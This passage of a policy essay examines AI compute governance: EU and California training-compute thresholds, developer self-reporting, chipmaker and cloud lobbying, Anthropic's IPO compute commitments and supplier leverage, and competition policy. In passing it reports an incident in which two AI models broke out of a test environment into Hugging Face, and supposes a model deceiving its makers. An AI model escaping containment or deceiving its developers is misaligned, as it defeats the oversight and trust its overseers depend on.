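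These models show that a threshold near the frontier won't contain an ability for long after someone has achieved it. They don't show that a small training budget is enough to reach the frontier, because most of their abilities came from larger models or followed methods that richer laboratories had already found. Heim and Koessler's filter seems suited to the worst risk if that risk comes from the first system to acquire a new ability, but not if it comes from thousands of people getting last year's abilities on modest hardware.

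The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers can now improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer, and Ord argued that rapid growth in this kind of computing could undermine governance built on training thresholds. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token to run. If it writes a million tokens about a problem instead of a thousand, the extra cost is roughly

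(8.1 × 10¹¹) × 10⁶ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

a little over half an hour of one H100's work at 40% of its peak. A thousandfold increase in thinking would therefore leave the training total unchanged.

Ord treated computing during training separately from computing by finished models, because developers can train the next model on long answers that took an earlier model a lot of computing to produce. The EU and California both count some of this computing. California includes reinforcement learning, and the EU also includes the use of a model to write private training data. The gap in the rules is therefore widest for finished models, whose use is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Someone who shares Ord's worry would want rules on how much computing a finished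 model uses, and cloud providers' meters would be the natural way to measure it.

### Too many models, or too few

Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by about mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. Only nine of the 33 estimates were high-precision, because many developers don't publish the size of their models or the amount of training data. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens more were likely to cross the EU threshold within months, so the mid-2025 count is well out of date.

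xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with scenarios from about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These projections extrapolate past trends and omit variants made from the same training run. There is no equally thorough public count for December 2026.

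Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced, and it misses smaller models that have gained abilities once found only above it. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, it would no longer automatically cover Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4, but it would also stop covering any more efficient model that had caught up with the frontier using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

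The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations and requires the Commission to adjust it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Experts and several governments had urged an update by April, but the Commission had not committed to one. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). These priorities would leave the EU more dependent on compute as a measure, although Hooker's evidence favours developing the other measures too.

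### Developers do their own counting

Almost all legal duties triggered by training compute fall on the developer, which estimates its own compute, decides which experiments to include and reports the result. Under the laws in force, a chipmaker such as Nvidia has no duty to tell anyone that a customer has enough chips for a very large training run. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have duties when they develop models themselves, but no separate duty to report a customer's large training run.

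The 2023 order was the main exception because it applied to anyone who held a large enough cluster, including a cloud provider. A regulator could have compared the laboratories' reports with those of the cluster holders. If a laboratory had declared 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP while its supplier's cluster had run at full use for two months, officials would have had a reason to question the declaration. Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers use their billing records to make such checks, but none of the laws in force requires this.

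Compute therefore serves mainly as a unit of measurement in these laws, which rely little on the concentrated supply chain that made chips attractive to regulators. A legislature could have used spending or test scores instead and left most of the duties unchanged. Thresholds are easier to pass into law because they require little from chip and cloud companies, but they also leave regulators without the independent check those companies could provide.

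A false report is still risky because employees know how long a training run lasted. California protects whistleblowers who report catastrophic dangers, and the AI Office has its own channel for them. Well-known laboratories would also struggle to hide a frontier model once they sold it, though a model kept inside the company is easier to hide. The EU's definition leaves out models used only for research before they reach the market, but California requires the largest developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

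An incident in July 2026 showed how much officials still depend on companies for information. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. When enforcement began, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each model on Epoch's outdated list.

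### What the law lets regulators do

None of the laws in force requires permission to start a training run or requires suppliers to withhold chips. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. The company would lose customers, but it could still train or use the model in California. The state laws give officials even less power over a release. They require the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, but this duty is weak for a company that promises little in its framework.

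Legislatures gave these powers purposes close to those of safety actors. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes threats to public health and security, and SB 53 covers an American company losing control of its model. Safety aims therefore have a firmer legal basis here than at any other point in the supply chain. They still have little influence in practice, because the laws mostly require information and precautions, and Congress could override the state rules.

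Developers' reports go to bodies with some responsibility for AI safety or public emergencies, whereas chip licences and location data go to BIS. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that New York's largest developers will also have to publish detailed documents on how they manage risks, which outside researchers can read. But the bodies that receive the reports mostly learn what a developer has calculated or noticed, and a cloud provider could hold records that contradict the developer's account without any regulator seeing them.

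A developer can stay below a threshold by training a smaller model, distilling a larger one or using more compute after training. A laboratory competing at the frontier would usually lose more in model ability than it would save in paperwork. Even at a low rental price of $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so a $1 million fine would add less than 1%. The EU's maximum fine is a stronger deterrent, since it could reach $600 million for a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue. If governments later used thresholds to forbid training or delay releases, developers would have much more reason to understate their compute, and regulators would need suppliers' records to catch them.

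## What chip and cloud companies want, and what AI laboratories owe them

Chipmakers and cloud companies could check what AI laboratories tell regulators about their training runs. But that would mean reporting on customers that pay them billions of dollars a year, including some they partly own. How much they would help restrain a laboratory depends on what they earn from it and what it could do without them.

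### Why Nvidia wants many customers

Nvidia has reason to want a wide range of buyers because some of its largest customers, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, design their own chips. Neoclouds and governments building national data centres mostly can't do that. Nvidia has invested in the neocloud CoreWeave, and in 2025 it promised to pay for capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell elsewhere. China used to be another large market, accounting for 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, according to The Wire China.

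While chips are scarce, a ban on sales to China costs Nvidia little because other customers buy the chips. Nvidia worries more about the long run. Programmers write software for a particular company's chips, and if Chinese developers all learn to use Huawei's, they may eventually offer the rest of the world a complete alternative. The first principle Huang listed for the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 was that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology.

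The interest in selling more chips conflicts with export controls, and even more with a worldwide limit on computing. It conflicts much less with safety tests for finished models, because these hardly change how many chips anyone buys.

The hyperscalers have more varied interests. They rent out chips, resell laboratories' models, own shares in the laboratories and compete with them. A cap on training would hurt all of these businesses, but a rule that kept chips away from foreign competitors might help them.

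### Nvidia and the "doomers"

Nvidia has often attacked advocates of chip controls as well as the controls. In May 2025 Anthropic supported tighter export rules and described smugglers who hid chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia answered that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". The following month Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei said about AI, and accused him of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this.

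That September, Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule a policy based on "doomer science fiction". In a podcast interview in January 2026, Huang complained that respected people had done damage by spreading a "doomer narrative", and questioned the motives of company heads who asked governments for regulation. Five people told The Wire China that in private meetings Nvidia's representatives had also dismissed supporters of export controls as dumb or uninformed.

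Huang has a point about motives. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and needs the chips they would otherwise buy, so it gains from the controls that Amodei defends on grounds of security and safety. But Nvidia has an equally plain interest in opposing the controls, and neither company's interest shows whether advanced AI is dangerous. Despite the quarrel, Nvidia pledged in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

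The American chipmaking equipment companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research complained that the 2022 controls handicapped them against foreign rivals, and they sent Congress and federal agencies many letters. But they also cooperated with officials on narrow rules. A person familiar with the talks told The Wire China that this cooperation had let them keep doing "a ton of business in China" and may have been a mistake by the government. A former senior Commerce official said that Nvidia, by contrast, "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more influence over where the line went if it had taken another approach. In 2023 the Commerce Department did propose letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the other agencies and the White House rejected this.

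### The GAIN AI Act

Nvidia won its clearest victory in Congress over the GAIN AI Act. The Senate passed a version of the act in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It would have required companies to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or another country of concern. Exporters would also have had to certify that they had no backlog of American orders and were not giving the foreign customer better terms.

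Nvidia said its foreign sales took nothing away from American customers and the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. Microsoft supported the bill publicly, and Amazon's cloud division told Senate staff privately that it did too, according to press reports that November. Both companies buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, so a rule that put American buyers first would have put them near the front of the queue. The bill would also have made it easier for trusted American companies to send chips to their own data centres abroad. Anthropic, which rents chips from such companies, also supported the bill.

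The White House opposed it, and Huang went to Washington to argue that it would do more harm than the AI Diffusion Rule. The House version of the defence bill had no such provision, and negotiators left it out of the final act in December 2025.

A month after the bill was defeated, BIS made priority for American customers a condition of H200 licences. In December 2026 Huang told senators that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He had helped to defeat the bill but now defended its principle, though Nvidia had objected to making it a legal duty.

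The bill set no conditions on how safely American buyers would use the chips. Safety advocates could support it to keep chips from China, while Amazon and Microsoft could support it because they would get more chips. Suppliers tend to support restrictions that, like this one, benefit them. American toolmakers would gain from the MATCH Act, and American cloud companies gain from the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

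Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a very different proposal in 2023. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, recorded that year that he had called for chips to be sold only to companies that could show they complied with safe and ethical uses of AI. Such a rule would apply to the suppliers' best American customers, and no large supplier is known to have adopted it. Suleyman later joined Microsoft to run its consumer AI business.

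### What the lobbying totals show

In federal disclosures for 2024, Nvidia reported spending about $640,000 on lobbying, Anthropic $720,000 and OpenAI $1.76 million. Among the cloud companies, Amazon spent about $19 million and Microsoft about $10 million. As the fight over exports grew, Nvidia's total rose to nearly $5 million in 2025 and Anthropic's to about $3 million. Nonprofit safety groups such as the CAIS Action Fund spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

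These figures are a poor measure of influence over chips. Amazon's total includes lobbying on everything from taxes to delivery drones. The filings also leave out grants to think tanks and fellowships, on which safety funders have spent much more than on lobbying. Nor do the filings measure access to officials. Huang's meeting with Trump in July 2025 was followed by licences for the H20, and no nonprofit could have bought that access with a larger lobbying budget. Even so, suppliers do not always win. Nvidia opposed the controls of 2022 and 2023, but both were imposed, and in November 2026 it accepted location checks that it had resisted for more than a year.

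### Whether Google's and Amazon's chips are weakening Nvidia

Anthropic's contracts show how far large buyers can now turn to chips other than Nvidia's. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports another $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Google and Amazon, which both design AI chips, account for 84% of the minimum spending with these three clouds. Anthropic will use some of that money to rent Nvidia chips, since both companies offer those too.

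Outside investors now also finance Google's TPU chips. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that a company set up to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Lenders would be unlikely to finance TPUs on that scale if they thought only Nvidia's chips had a future.

Yet Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. Its rivals have weakened its bargaining position with its largest customers, who can threaten to use their own designs, but have not reduced its sales. As long as every good chip finds a buyer, Nvidia can lose market share and still grow very fast. Whether rivals can reduce its sales will become clear when supply catches up with demand.

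The change has mixed effects on efforts to govern AI through chips. Google's and Amazon's designs still need TSMC's factories and memory from the same three companies, so those chokepoints are as narrow as before. But as Nvidia's share falls, controls built around it cover less of the world's computing power; its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, doesn't locate Google's TPUs, for example.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

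Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a laboratory that put safety first, and the company says its purpose is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It also depends heavily on suppliers, and had to disclose how heavily in late 2026 because it was selling shares to the public.

Its filing of early November listed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing. A week later the figure was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, so four more quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's bill. From October 2027 to the end of 2030 the commitments average

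(451.6 − 70.7) / 3.25 ≈ $117 billion a year.

By coincidence, that is almost exactly what Anthropic kept from its share sale, after fees. The sale would thus pay for one such year.

Anthropic may not have to pay the full total. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier figure, nearly a quarter, is subject to conditions or termination rights. Sean points out that payments to the three clouds also fall due only as they deliver the capacity. But Anthropic owes those minimums whether or not it uses the computers. It can leave early if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), and it can drop parts of the Microsoft deal if they arrive too late or not at all.

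Most of Anthropic's own customers face no such obligation. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

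This is a serious constraint for a company that might one day need to slow down. If Anthropic found signs that its next model was deceiving its makers and held it back for a year, it would still owe the rent, and customers could move to a competitor with a newer model. Amodei has said that too little capacity would also send customers elsewhere. He has also said that he plans for growth near the low end of what he expects, so that Anthropic can pay even if demand disappoints. Nothing public shows that the company has also set money aside for a voluntary pause, although with over $100 billion in new cash it could afford a short one.

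Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will not slow frontier development by itself, because it thinks a slowdown works only across the whole industry (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Competition alone could explain that position, but the commitments make it more expensive to change.

### Shares without votes

Suppliers have also become some of the laboratories' largest owners. In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $26 billion of stock privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC at the public offer price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). After the sale Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Google paid about $10 billion of the $26 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. The other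 four together bought about $12.5 billion, less than 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price, though Microsoft and Nvidia had also pledged money a year earlier.

| Supplier | Stake in Anthropic | Anthropic's minimum spending | Stake in OpenAI | OpenAI's contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | $110 billion, to 2036 | Agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion | About $138 billion |
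| Google | 13.4% | $121.3 billion, to 2033 | None disclosed | Value not disclosed |
| Microsoft | Small | $44.9 billion | About 27% in October 2025, diluted since | $250 billion |
| Nvidia | Small | None disclosed | Agreed in February 2026 to invest $30 billion | Sells mostly through cloud companies |

OpenAI's figures are less certain because it has not published a filing like Anthropic's. AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing, 89% of it from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratories and their suppliers therefore depend on each other. Oracle has about $300 billion of these contracts, all from OpenAI. A supplier that cut off one of the two laboratories would lose a customer it could not easily replace.

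The suppliers' shares in Anthropic carry no votes, except where the law requires them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts that majority at four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and that the founders and employees together could overrule it.

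### Whether a supplier can veto a dangerous model

No published contract gives a supplier the right to stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model because it is dangerous, but such a right could exist in unpublished terms. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the 33 documents attached to the October filing and found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out, including prices and the targets that must be met before some of the money is released. A hidden veto is unlikely, because companies may withhold only terms they consider immaterial to investors, and a power to halt Anthropic's main product would be hard to describe as immaterial.

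The visible conditions concern money and deliveries. Google could tie up to $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, and after the November sale $10 billion of its funding was still to come. Amazon's funding depends on how much capacity is in place, and AMD's on the delivery of its chips. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. In three years, a billion dollars of rent would grow to about $1.31 billion at the lower rate and $1.47 billion at the higher.

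These terms give suppliers leverage over Anthropic that their shares do not. Zinner cautions that the existence of the rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company. But the incentive is clear enough, since a laboratory gets money from Google by raising revenue and nothing extra for delaying a model that worries it.

SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX can cancel for any reason, so it could in principle use that right to stop a dangerous project, but it could equally use it to take the chips back for its own laboratory, SpaceXAI, or to negotiate a better price.

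Cloud companies also have leverage over AI laboratories' sales. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own needs first when computing power is short, or favour competitors they have invested in. Lichtenberg quotes its admission that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

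Microsoft and OpenAI once came closer to a real veto through a joint Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI said in 2023 that the board had to approve any model above a certain level of capability before either company released it. But Microsoft, the supplier, had skipped this check in 2022, when it tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India before the board approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times about the test in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the main terms the companies announced covered intellectual property, revenue and cloud spending, and did not give Microsoft a veto over dangerous models.

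Owning part of a laboratory also makes a supplier less likely to refuse it anything. Amazon's minimum income from Anthropic averages $11 billion a year, while its shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the offer price. If cutting Anthropic off reduced the value of those shares by only a tenth, Amazon would lose about $16 billion in addition to the income.

### When suppliers have cut off a customer

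Cloud companies sometimes refuse service. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because of violent posts on the site. Some Amazon employees had demanded the move. Parler was back online within about five weeks, using a smaller host.

Microsoft's refusal in September 2025 was more closely related to AI. The previous month, the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company began a review, then shut off some of the unit's storage and AI services but continued its other work for the Israeli military, such as cybersecurity.

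Journalists, employees and campaigners demanded this refusal, but no government did. The reason was privacy and human rights, not concern that an AI system might escape control. How Microsoft reached its decision still matters for AI safety. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records, such as the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands, and had not looked at the customer's content. Heim and colleagues had expected that providers could learn a good deal from such records, but Microsoft had held them all along and acted only after reporters told it what to look for. The Guardian also reported that the unit had quickly moved the data and planned to take it to Amazon.

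In 2026 the US government tried to use suppliers against Anthropic, which had set limits on the use of its model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement. It thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that a contractor could not dictate how the military used what it bought.

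On 27 February, after a deadline passed, Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label associated with foreign adversaries. He declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with the company. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Hegseth's announcement, read literally, required Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which sell to the military, to stop dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic would have lost nearly all of its computing power. It argued that the law let him restrict only the use of Claude in military contracts. The three cloud companies said they would keep offering Claude to customers other than the military, and Microsoft also backed Anthropic in court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked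 the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public stance, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

The suppliers did not cut Anthropic off, and by November they were buying its shares. Their strong commercial reasons to resist protected a laboratory's safety limits in this case, but would protect a reckless laboratory just as well. The attempt also showed that whoever can order suppliers to refuse service can punish a developer for being too cautious, a danger that gets little attention in most proposals for governing compute.

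### Competition policy as an alternative

The AI Now Institute regards the concentration of computing power as the problem itself. In 2023 it argued that a few companies' control over chips and cloud services determines who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits. Cloud companies that have spent heavily on hardware gain when people believe that AI needs enormous models. They also have a reason to protect their position by releasing products too early and tying customers to their own services.

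OpenAI's history supports part of this argument. It began as a nonprofit but, according to the AI Now Institute, created a for-profit arm because it needed vast computing power and had little cash after Elon Musk left. The institute says the same need for computing power led to Microsoft's $10 billion investment. On this view, suppliers shaped how a safety-minded laboratory developed long before regulators considered asking them to restrain it.

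The institute was wary of others who wanted to use the same concentration for their own ends. These included people who hoped export controls would reduce the risk of extinction and who, it said, ignored more immediate harms. It looked to antitrust enforcement and to earlier non-discrimination rules, which make the owner of essential infrastructure serve all customers on equal terms, as railways and telephone companies had to. It also doubted that public money for researchers' computing would change much, since an early US plan would have paid the existing cloud companies to provide it.

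Competition authorities have examined the laboratories' ties to suppliers but have not broken them. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that the deals gave cloud companies access to sensitive information and, in some cases, consultation rights. The staff also said the deals required laboratories to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. Lina Khan, who had opened the inquiry as the commission's head, said in November 2026 that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Britain's competition authority found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI by 2019 but did not control it, and took no action.

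Defenders of compute governance can reply that breaking up suppliers would make oversight harder. Sastry and colleagues rely on suppliers being few, because a regulator can inspect three cloud companies more thoroughly than three hundred, and a customer refused by one has fewer places to go. The uncertainty over Megaspeed's chips illustrates the concern. A duty to serve everyone equally would also stop a provider from turning away a customer it considered dangerous, unless the law made an exception and let a public body decide when it applied.

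This reply works better against some competition policies than others. Splitting Amazon's cloud business into ten companies would give inspectors ten firms to watch. Banning Amazon from owning shares in the laboratories it supplies would not change the number of cloud companies, and would remove one reason for Amazon to protect those laboratories from scrutiny. The laboratories would lose a source of money, but perhaps a less important one than before. In November 2026 Anthropic received $91.6 billion from public investors, before fees, and $26 billion from suppliers.

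If cloud companies owned no shares in AI laboratories, they would still have contracts with them. A cloud company with no stake in Anthropic would want Anthropic's $110 billion just as much, and would have no more reason to report a customer unless a law required it to.
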